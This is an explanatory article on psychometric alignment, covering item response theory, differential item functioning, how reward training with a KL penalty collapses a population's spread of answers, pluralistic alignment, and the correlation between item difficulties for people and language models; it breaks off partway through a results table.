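# Psychometric Alignment of Language Models with the Variation in Human Answers

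## Background: tests, populations and models that answer as people

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that uses people's answers to questions to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as mathematical ability or introversion. Its methods can also be applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychometric alignment is the degree to which a model's answers to a test or questionnaire reproduce the variation in a given population's answers. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for one measure, the correlation between how hard each question is for people and how hard it is for models. More broadly, the term covers any match between the variation in models' answers and the variation in people's answers that test theory can measure.

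Suppose a test publisher has written new mathematics questions for 11-year-olds. Before any child sees them, the publisher wants to know which questions nearly everyone will get right, which most children will get wrong, and whether some children will get any wrong for reasons unrelated to mathematics. The publisher could ask a language model to answer as the children would. This helps only if the model makes mistakes on the same questions as the children, because a model that solves every problem gives the publisher no more information than the answer key.

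The established method is to try questions on children, and it is slow. England's national tests for this age group take two to three years to develop, according to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Test development handbook 2024*. The agency, part of the Department for Education, has a draft question tried on about 60 pupils from at least two schools, then on about 300 pupils, and then on about 1,000. It can amend or drop the question along the way, and simple arithmetic questions may skip the early rounds. Schools selected for trials have to take part, under the government's guidance on *Statutory participation in trialling of national curriculum assessments*. Trials are still being run, and NFER's *2026 item validation trial of key stage 2 test materials* explains to schools asked to try new reading tests that the aim is to test the questions, not the pupils.

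Newly written questions have no recorded answers. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026), like other work on automated testing, calls this the "cold-start" problem. It describes simulated students as an inexpensive signal for reviewing such questions, for example for finding wrong options that confuse people. Outside exams, He-Yueya and colleagues point to researchers who have models fill in opinion surveys or repeat social-science experiments in place of human participants, and to trainee teaching assistants who practise on simulated students. Simulated beginners are poor practice for teachers if they never misunderstand anything.

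### Items, response matrices and pass rates

Test theory calls a single question an item. Give a set of items to a group of people, write down every answer in a table with one row per person and one column per item, and the result is a response matrix. Here is a very small one, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
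| Pupil B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pupil C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pupil D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Each row gives a pupil's score, and each column gives an item's pass rate, or facility, which is the share of respondents who answered it correctly. Comparing average scores would miss these individual scores and pass rates. It would also miss that pupils C and D have the same score but know different things, and that items 1 and 2 have the same pass rate although different pupils failed them.

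The pass rate also depends on who sat the test. Pupils at a selective school will raise every pass rate, even on the same questions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, separates the two influences by estimating each person's ability and each item's difficulty together from the same matrix. According to FFT Education Datalab's *How reliable are Key Stage 2 tests* (2019), in most analyses of England's national tests ability follows a bell curve on a scale from −4 to +4, and the numbers have no meaning outside that test.

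### The Rasch model

In the simplest IRT model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Statisticians also call it the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL. Take a stronger pupil with an ability of 1 and a weaker one with an ability of −1, and give both an easy item and a hard one. For the stronger pupil on the easy item, ability minus difficulty is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82. The other three cells follow in the same way:

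| | Easy item (difficulty −0.5) | Hard item (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger pupil (ability 1) | 82% | 50% |
| Weaker pupil (ability −1) | 38% | 12% |

The 50% follows from the definition of an item's difficulty as the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. In a large class with equal numbers of both kinds of pupil, the expected pass rates would be about 60% and 31%. In a class of only stronger pupils, they would be 82% and 50%. The pass rates change with the class, but the two difficulties stay the same. The Rasch model also makes the strong assumption that the odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are higher on the easy item than on the hard one by the same factor for everyone, strong or weak. In the table, that factor is about 4.5 for both pupils.

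Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so the software estimates them from the matrix. Any proposed set of values gives a probability for each answer that people gave. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole matrix, and the software searches for the values that make it largest. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which treats abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over them, leaving only the item values to estimate. This procedure normally needs hundreds or thousands of people, who answer at most about 100 questions each.

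Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts often set it at the average ability of the group tested. Difficulties estimated from two separate groups, such as people and models, therefore do not share a zero point. Instead of comparing the values directly, researchers correlate the two lists of difficulties to see whether the items that are hard for one group are also hard for the other.

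Many large testing programmes use a richer formula. The three-parameter model, as Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, set it out, adds a discrimination value *a*, for how sharply the item separates more able from less able people, and a guessing value *c*, the chance that someone far below the required level still gets it right:

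P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.25 (the chance that a blind guess among four options is right), the weaker pupil's chance of answering the hard item correctly rises from 12% to 34%.

### When an item is harder for one group

All of this assumes that an item is equally difficult for everyone of the same ability, a property test theory calls parameter invariance. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this property holds in practice, though Rupp notes in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models* that it is not uncommon for researchers to think it does. For example, if an item requires one subtraction but presents it in a long sentence about a yard sale, a child who is still learning English may get it wrong despite being able to subtract. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group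 than for another even among people of equal ability.

Liu and Bradley (2021), in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, looked for such items in PISA 2012, an international test of 15-year-olds. They estimated Rasch difficulties on 76 mathematics items for two groups of American students, 4,196 who spoke the language of the test at home and 670 who spoke another. One item had an estimated difficulty of 0.82 for the first group and 1.56 for the second. By the formula, a student with an ability of 1 would have a 54% chance of answering it correctly in the first group and a 36% chance in the second. A gap in pass rates alone would not show that the item was harder for students of equal ability, since it could mean only that one group knew less mathematics.

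Fourteen of the 76 items differed between the groups on this comparison. Nine were harder for the students with another home language, and five were harder for the rest. Liu and Bradley ran two other statistical methods on the same data, and neither flagged any of those five, so a flag from only one method deserves some caution.

Martiniello (2009), in *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, studied which kinds of wording make mathematics items harder for English learners. The data came from a state test that 68,839 American fourth graders took, 3,179 of them English learners. Experts rated the grammar and the non-mathematical vocabulary of 34 right-or-wrong items. The more complex the language, the greater the extra difficulty for English learners of equal mathematical ability (a correlation of 0.58). The items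 with large gaps tended to have sentences with several nested clauses, everyday words that children learn at home and not at school, words with more than one meaning, or references to mainstream American culture. Equations and diagrams that showed the mathematical relationships reduced the effect, but pictures of the objects in the story did not. Wording and diagrams together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in DIF. This result is correlational and comes from one test, and Martiniello warns that DIF can indicate bias but does not prove it. Differences in what the two groups had been taught could also play a part. The Standards and Testing Agency likewise looks for a reasoned explanation before it considers an item biased.

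A set of language models can serve as the second group. He-Yueya and colleagues based their measure, the difficulty correlation, on the idea that if a test works the same way for models as for children, the two lists of difficulties should correlate. But the comparison needs a response matrix from the models with many rows that differ from one another, and one model answering once supplies only a single row.

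### Artificial test-takers before chatbots

Researchers met this problem before large chatbots existed, and solved it by training networks of varying ability. Lalor, Wu and Yu wanted to estimate how difficult the items were in two language tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. For each task they trained 1,000 small neural networks, each on a random portion of the training data with some of the correct labels swapped for wrong ones. Networks trained on more data with fewer wrong labels did better, so the group covered a wide range of ability.

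For comparison, Lalor and colleagues had answers from 1,000 online workers to a sample of the same items. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulties was 0.41 for the sentence task and 0.33 for the reviews. A more complex type of network raised these figures to 0.50 and 0.39. When they split the human workers into two halves, the correlation between the halves was about 0.99 on both tasks. The machine difficulties therefore reflected some of what people find hard but left out a great deal. This gap does not matter for some purposes. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024), for example, uses crowds of models to estimate the difficulty of machine-learning training examples, which are far too numerous for people to label one by one.

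Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, applied the idea to language models. They evaluated 240 models that varied in design, size and amount of training, and treated each as an "individual". On a test of linguistic reasoning, the models predicted the statistical properties of the items consistently well for some kinds of question and consistently poorly for others. The human answers came from online workers, who sometimes click at random, but excluding everyone with a low score would have removed the variation the study was meant to measure. Laverghetta and colleagues therefore asked for a written justification of each answer, which helped to distinguish people who were struggling from people who were not trying.

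### Four ways to get varied answers from a language model

Training hundreds of today's large models for this purpose would cost far too much, so researchers mostly get the variation from existing models.

The method that needs the least computation is to read the answer probabilities. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score and converts the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, one can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly, without generating any text. Säuberli and colleagues did this with 18 models. They asked each question four times and averaged the results, rotating the options through every position because their order affects the models' answers. If a model gives B a probability of 0.6, that figure can represent the 60% of a population who choose B, or one average pupil's chance of choosing it. The method does not produce a row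 of answers for each pupil, so it cannot show whether the pupils who miss item 3 are the same ones who miss item 7.

Asking a model the same question many times and recording its answers produces rows of data. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for the options before they become probabilities. If the scores for four options are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the leading option has a probability of 81% at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 2. Near 0, the model gives its top answer almost every time. But if each question goes into a fresh prompt, the rows differ only by chance. In the terms of the Rasch model, every simulated respondent then has the same ability, unlike the students in any real class.

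Pooling different models brings in real differences in ability. He-Yueya and colleagues put 50 mathematics questions to ten open models, 15 times each across three temperatures, which gave a matrix of 150 rows. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports a similar experiment from 2024, in which Park and colleagues grouped models of different families and sizes into ability levels and had them answer questions from a database course. The resulting difficulties correlated only weakly with those of real students (0.348), so models can differ widely in ability and still find different questions hard than people do.

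Persona prompting means telling one model to answer as a described person. A prompt from He-Yueya and colleagues begins "Pretend that you are an 11-year-old student" and gives the child's gender and entitlement to free school meals. Other researchers describe the child's level of attainment instead. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students of varying ability answer mathematics questions, and the researchers estimate the questions' difficulty by fitting an IRT model to the answers. Persona prompting is the only one of the four methods in which the researcher states which population the model should resemble. However, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* cautions that simulated ability levels do not always match those of real students. Researchers can also combine the methods. He-Yueya and colleagues ran their personas at a temperature of 0.7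 so that two simulated children with the same description could give different answers.

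## One preferred answer or a population's spread of answers

All four methods start from already trained models, and developers usually train chatbots to give the answers that people rate most highly. Those answers can differ a great deal from the ones people would give themselves. Suppose a town asks its residents whether to spend a grant on a library (A) or a swimming pool (B), and 60% choose A. A developer could train a model towards any of three targets.

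Under single-preference alignment, the developer scores each possible answer y with a number r(y), called the reward. The model should always give the answer with the highest reward, which here is A.

Under distributional alignment, the model's probability of giving each answer to a question should equal the share of the population that gives that answer. If 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B, the model should answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

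In its strictest form, psychometric alignment also covers how answers combine across questions. If the survey has 20 questions, a simulated respondent (one row of answers from the model) should give any particular set of 20 answers with a probability equal to the share of residents who gave that set. A model that achieves this also matches the shares on each question, but a model can match the shares on every question and still combine answers differently from the residents. Twenty questions with two options each allow more than a million combinations, so researchers instead compare summaries of the response matrix, such as item difficulties or the correlations between items.

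### What reward training does to a 60/40 split

The standard way to train a model to give answers that people rate highly is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in three steps in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of the model's answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

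The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Rasch formula again, with the reward of A in place of the person's ability and the reward of B in place of the item's difficulty. If 60% of people prefer A, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The reward model pools everyone's choices, so this gap is the same whether 60% of residents always want the library or every resident wants it on six days out of ten. The rewards therefore show the 60/40 split but not who is on which side.

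If the model were rewarded for nothing else, it would always answer A, since moving any probability from B to A raises the average reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that a majority of 51% would be enough. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this step. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

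where p(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and p_ref(y) is the reference model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

A short calculation gives the best possible p, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a term with a multiplier λ to enforce that, and then sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

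r(y) − β × (ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln p(y) = ln p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

p(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The same solution applies to a popular shortcut, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, that trains on the comparisons directly and skips the separate reward model. For the town's question, dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the odds of the trained model answering A:

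p(A)/p(B) = (p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)) × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model is evenly split between A and B. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 and the trained model says A 60% of the time, as the residents do. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 57.7, and it says A 98.3% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other majorities:

| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
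|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The right-hand columns show realistic values of β. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power.

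These figures describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Stopping early leaves the model short of the optimum, but further training would move it toward 98.3% rather than 60%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that, in common settings such as a low β, the optimal distribution is itself concentrated on few answers.

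### Training on people's own answers

Now suppose the developer trains the model on the residents' own answers, one resident at a time, with cross-entropy, the loss that language models learn from when they first learn to predict text. The loss on one answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. If the model says A with probability q, its average loss over the town is

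loss(q) = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0.6. The loss there is 0.673. It is 0.693 for an evenly split model and 1.64 for one that answers A 98.3% of the time, because that model gives almost no probability to the answer that 40% of the residents gave. The Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons with the same kind of loss, so its reward gap still reflects the 60/40 split, which is lost only when the language model trains on that reward.

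In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) concluded that a model trained only to predict text should be closer to the spread of people's answers than the chatbot made from it. They compared the two versions of several models on an international opinion survey and a 120-question personality test, measuring the distance between the model's answer shares and the population's, with 0 meaning the shares are equal. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after. For Gemma 7B on the personality test, it rose from 0.29 to 0.56. The one exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though Sorensen and colleagues were unsure whether the older version they had access to was the unaligned one. The developers had aligned these models in different ways, so reward training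 may not account for the whole change.

### When the reference model already leans one way

A β of 1 gave the right result above only because the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model outputs A 90% of the time, training at β = 1 raises the odds of A to 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so the trained model outputs A 93% of the time. If the reference model outputs A only 20% of the time, the odds after training are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the trained model outputs A 27% of the time, although most residents prefer it. If the reference model never outputs A, the trained model won't either, however large the majority that prefers A.

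Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preference. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL penalty with other standard measures of distance from the reference model does not remove the bias. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any concentration on a few high-reward answers under stronger optimisation, whether the cause is a small β or a reference model that already favours some answers.

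Reference models often strongly favour one answer over another. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B generate two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Its relative preference for one over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so it shrinks quickly as the answer grows, and a short answer can be far more probable than an equally good long one. Length would not affect a survey question that the model answers with a single letter, but the model can favour one letter for other reasons, such as what appeared most often in its training data.

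### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the trained model's shares equal the reward model's, a property they call preference matching. They proved that only one penalty does this, apart from terms that don't affect the result. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, so training maximises the average of r(y) − ln p(y). The best p(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)), so in the town's case the trained model answers A 60% of the time, regardless of the reference model.

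Removing the reference model caused a new problem, because it had also kept the text readable. Meaningless strings of text far outnumber meaningful ones, and a reward model trained only on real answers may give some of the meaningless ones high scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and lower is usually better. In the first experiments, one small model (OPT-1.3B) had a perplexity of about 2,344 under the new objective, compared with about 7 under the standard one. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the old penalty for the rest.

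To measure the match, they compared the language model's relative probabilities for pairs of generated answers with the reward model's preferences, so that a score of 0 would be perfect. The revised method improved the score from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though both scores are still well above 0. With the reward scaled differently, the Llama gain was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Llama's better match on pairs of answers in the run that scored 1.57 did not bring more variety overall. Its answers were more than twice as long as under standard training and less varied by the usual measure (an entropy of 0.79 against 1.05).

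Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken its pull. The KL penalty does two jobs at once: it keeps the model's text close to the reference model's, and it rewards variety. They give the second job its own weight, α, which leads to

p(y) proportional to p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

The reference model that says A 90% of the time would say it 99.8% of the time after standard training at β = 0.1. With the same β and α = 1, the trained model says A 65% of the time, close to the residents' 60%.

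In tests on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, this method produced more varied answers than standard training at the same quality. But quality fell when α was high, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results between the standard setting and the proportional one. One explanation they offer is that some disagreement is error. The raters behind one of their datasets disagreed in 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. Exaggerating the majority view then works like taking a vote, which helps a developer who wants good answers but would mislead one who wants to know how many people disagree.

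For questions with one-letter answers, raising the sampling temperature is a simpler correction. A temperature of 10 would turn the 98.3% from the first example back into exactly 60%, because it undoes the tenth power. This requires knowing the right temperature, and it does not carry over to longer text, where the temperature acts on every word separately. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, one story broke down into fragments of computer code at a temperature of only 1.4.

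Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single reward and trains the model to play a game in which an answer wins if people prefer it to the opponent's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this method can preserve minority preferences when no single answer beats every other by a majority, which is likely if there are many answers and people rank them in many different ways. It would not help with the town's grant, because the library beats the only alternative and the best strategy is therefore to answer A every time.

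None of these corrections would make a model answer like a class of 11-year-olds, because they all start from what people prefer. If 60% of pupils answer a mathematics item correctly, and 95% of the adults who compare answers prefer the correct one, a model that matches those preferences perfectly will get the item right 95% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only on questions with no single correct answer. To reproduce the pupils' mistakes, a developer needs the pupils' answers or other information about how the pupils differ.

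### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A model can handle disagreement badly in ways other than always giving the majority's answer, and matching the population's shares is only one good way to handle it. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, each with a different standard for a good answer to the town's question.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views the public finds acceptable. If asked about the grant, the model would present the case for the library and the case for the pool. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly can give weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

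A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user names, such as a culture, a political school or a value. If the user asks for the view of a keen swimmer, the model should argue for the pool. The main danger is stereotyping. If the description is too broad, the model may treat people who differ from one another as if they were all the same.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer with the same probability as a stated population does. This property is also called distributional alignment. Sorensen and colleagues recommend such models for simulating populations and piloting surveys, but note that their randomness would be unwelcome in customer service. The models also reproduce harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, unless the developer filters them out.

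The choice of population matters as much as the kind of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the three kinds and adds the question of whose judgements should count as correct, which could be those of everyone, one country or a smaller group. A model could perfectly match the spread of answers across the whole town and still misrepresent its teenagers.

Psychometric alignment is closest to distributional pluralism, but Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism for one prompt at a time. A model that drew every answer independently, as if a different person replied to each question, could satisfy their definition but not the psychometric one.

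Psychometric alignment often involves steering too, since persona prompting steers a model towards a described population. Overton pluralism fits psychometric alignment worst, because a balanced summary of two views can't be an entry in a response matrix. Its window of reasonable answers also leaves out most wrong answers, which a simulated class of students has to include.

The difficulty correlation measures only part of psychometric alignment, since it can be high even when the models answer each item correctly far more often than people do.

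*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a training method that comes closer to the full target. Developers sort the people who rate answers into groups, fit a separate reward model to each group, and sample answers from a mixture of the resulting models. If 60% of residents belong to a group that always wants the library, a simulated respondent could come from that group 60% of the time. Keeping the respondent in the same group for the whole questionnaire would also make their answers consistent with one another, at least to the extent that the groups capture how people differ.

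### Advice on dilemmas that divide people

Recent chatbots tend to settle on one answer even where people are evenly divided. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, using dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires. They kept the 155 statements measuring empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness that they could turn into advice. A language model wrote 16 short requests for advice from each statement, each with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained.

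For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then judged which action was preferable. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 25 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and took 20 answers from each model at a temperature of 1. The models answered in their own words, in at most two sentences, but had to recommend one of the two actions. Another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' own for all 100 replies they checked.

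For each scenario, the gap is the difference between the percentage of people who chose the action that shows the trait and the percentage of a model's replies that recommended it. The gap was widest where people were most divided, and for most models it shrank as people agreed more. When people split evenly, the largest possible gap is 50 points, and many models came close to it because nearly all their replies recommended the same action.

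A second measure, agreement, is the share of answers for the more popular of the two actions, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. Where people were evenly split, the average agreement among a model's own replies was above 91%. With one reply from each of ten different models, agreement never fell below 83%, so switching to another chatbot would seldom have given a user the other answer.

Ten people give only a rough estimate of what a population thinks. When the population leans 65 to 35, a panel of ten will split evenly about 15% of the time. But if people agreed as strongly as the models do, at around 90%, a panel would split evenly only about once in 670 scenarios, so chance in the panels cannot explain the difference.

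The rule that the models must commit to one action matters more. Without it, most of them hedged by saying that both options were possible, which is closer to Overton pluralism. The results therefore describe what happens when a user insists on a clear recommendation. The people were allowed to call the two actions about equal, but they did so in only 7% of their judgements, and excluding those judgements did not change the main conclusions.

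The reward formula explains part of this pattern. At an exact 50/50 split, the reward gap is zero, and training should leave the reference model's shares unchanged. But a slight preference for one answer in the training data is enough to produce strong agreement. With an even reference model and β at 0.1, a preference of 56 to 44 becomes 92 to 8. A reference model that already favors one answer would have a similar effect. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not test the same models before and after reward training, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributes. They present the comparison as a diagnosis and leave open whether an assistant should vary its advice as people do.

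The models also sometimes went against the majority. Where 80% to 90% of people agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite action in roughly 15% to 20% of scenarios. In one dilemma, a person has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human judges advised waiting, while Grok 4 advised booking at once.

*Who Owns That?* (2026) found a similar mixture in judgements about property, where people and models divided points among rival claimants to an object. The models converged on one view more often than people did. In a case about an iron sword, one group of people gave its maker around 14 points and a larger group gave around 70, while the models converged on 70. But in another case, people agreed on 100 points for the later of two finders, while the models split into two groups, at 40 and 70.

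## Agreement on which questions are hard

The difficulty correlation measures how far models and people agree on which questions are hard. He-Yueya and colleagues introduced it in July 2024 and applied it to the models of that time. Lalor and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison in 2019, but He-Yueya and colleagues turned it into a general measure, tried it on simulated groups whose differences they had set, and worked out a ceiling and a floor for judging the scores.

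### From two response matrices to one number

The calculation needs a group of people and a group of simulated respondents who answer the same items. The researcher marks every answer right or wrong, which gives two response matrices, and fits a Rasch model to each matrix separately. The groups can differ in size, and no simulated respondent has to correspond to a particular person, because only the item difficulties go into the next step. With h for an item's difficulty among people and m for its difficulty among models, that step is Pearson's correlation across all the items:

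difficulty correlation = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

where h̄ and m̄ are the average difficulties. A value of 1 means that the two lists fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Take four items with these difficulties:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
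| Models | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Both averages are zero, so the top of the fraction is 1.5 + 0 − 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.5. The bottom is √(5 × 3.5), or about 4.18, and the correlation is 0.84. The easiest and hardest items are the same for the models and for people, but the two in the middle are in the opposite order.

Subtracting 2 from every model difficulty would leave the correlation at 0.84, because the average would also fall by 2. The model and human difficulty scales therefore don't need a common zero point, but the correlation can't show whether the models are far better at the test than the people.

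Researchers who study test fairness compare how difficult each item is for two groups, to find and remove the items that differ. He-Yueya and colleagues keep all the items and score models by how closely the item difficulties for models and humans agree overall.

### Simulated groups with known differences

He-Yueya and colleagues first tested the correlation on simulated students. They drew 50 item difficulties from a normal distribution, drew abilities for two groups, and used the Rasch formula to generate each student's answers. In some conditions they swapped the true difficulties between the groups for 5, 10 or all 50 items, which creates differential item functioning (DIF). They then estimated the difficulties from the answers alone, as they would have to with real people, and repeated every condition 20 times.

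In each condition, group 1's abilities followed a bell curve centred on 0. These are the average correlations:

| Abilities in group 2 | Items with DIF | 200 students in each group | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and closer together | 0 | 0.945 | 0.920 (200 and 100) |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 0 | 0.946 | 0.913 (200 and 100) |
| Same as group 1 | 0 | 0.954 | 0.905 (150 and 150) |
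| Same as group 1 | 5 | 0.873 | 0.863 (150 and 150) |
| Same as group 1 | 10 | 0.814 | 0.784 (150 and 150) |
| Same as group 1 | 50 | 0.372 | 0.288 (150 and 150) |

Differences in ability barely affected the correlation. Without DIF, it would be 1 for infinitely large groups, and the shortfall of about 0.05 is estimation noise. The pass rate of a medium-difficulty item has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 students and about 4 with 150. This noise is why the smaller groups had lower correlations, and why even a set of models that matched the human population perfectly would not be expected to reach 1.

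DIF reduced the correlation much more than differences in ability did. Ten items out of 50 is close to the share that Liu and Bradley flagged among American students with different home languages (14 of 76), though the swapped difficulties may have been further apart than the real ones. When all 50 items had DIF, the correlation still averaged 0.37 and varied a good deal from run to run. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that models and people find the same items hard, even if it differs significantly from zero.

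### The same scores on different questions

Many researchers have used a simpler check, which is to compare total scores. He-Yueya and colleagues showed what this can miss by shuffling children's real answers to mathematics questions. Within each child's row, they randomly rearranged which questions were right and which were wrong. A child with 30 correct answers still had 30, but on a random selection of questions.

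Here is one possible shuffle for four pupils and three items, with 1 for a correct answer:

| | Original answers | Shuffled answers | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Pupil B | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Pupil C | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Pupil D | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Pass rates | 75%, 75%, 25% | 25%, 75%, 75% | |

Every pupil keeps the same score, but the third question changes from the hardest to one of the two easiest. In the real data, with far more pupils and questions, shuffling moved the questions' pass rates towards the overall average. The difficulty correlation between the original and the shuffled answers was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. A publisher who looked only at the scores would have judged the shuffled class a perfect copy, although it contained no information about which questions were hard.

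### Three populations and their ceilings

The next step was to find real answers for comparison. Few public datasets were suitable, because most include students' answers but not the text of the questions, which a model needs in order to answer them. He-Yueya and colleagues chose three datasets.

Eedi is an online platform for teaching mathematics. Its data come from multiple-choice questions that pupils in England, mostly aged 11 and 12, answered between September 2018 and May 2020. The questions existed only as images, so the researchers extracted the text and left out any question with a graph or diagram. One remaining question asks what else must be a factor of a number that has 9 as a factor, with the options 3, "4 and 5", 18 and "Impossible to say".

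WordBank is a database of early vocabulary. Parents of American children aged 16 to 30 months reported whether their child could say each word on a list. Each item is therefore a word, and a "correct" answer means the child says it.

The third dataset comes from Duolingo, the language-learning app, and covers English speakers learning Spanish. Learners met the same word many times, so the researchers averaged each person's results on a word and rounded the average to right or wrong.

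They randomly chose 50 items from each dataset and a group of people who had answered all of them. To measure how well groups of people agree, they correlated the item difficulties from this group with those from 20 other samples of the same size. The average correlation is the ceiling, the most a simulated population could reasonably be expected to reach. For the floor, they used respondents who guess at random, with a 25% chance of being right on Eedi's four-option questions and 50% on the two vocabulary sets.

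| Dataset | Full dataset | People in the test set | Human ceiling | Random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | 2,287 pupils, 573 questions | 150 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
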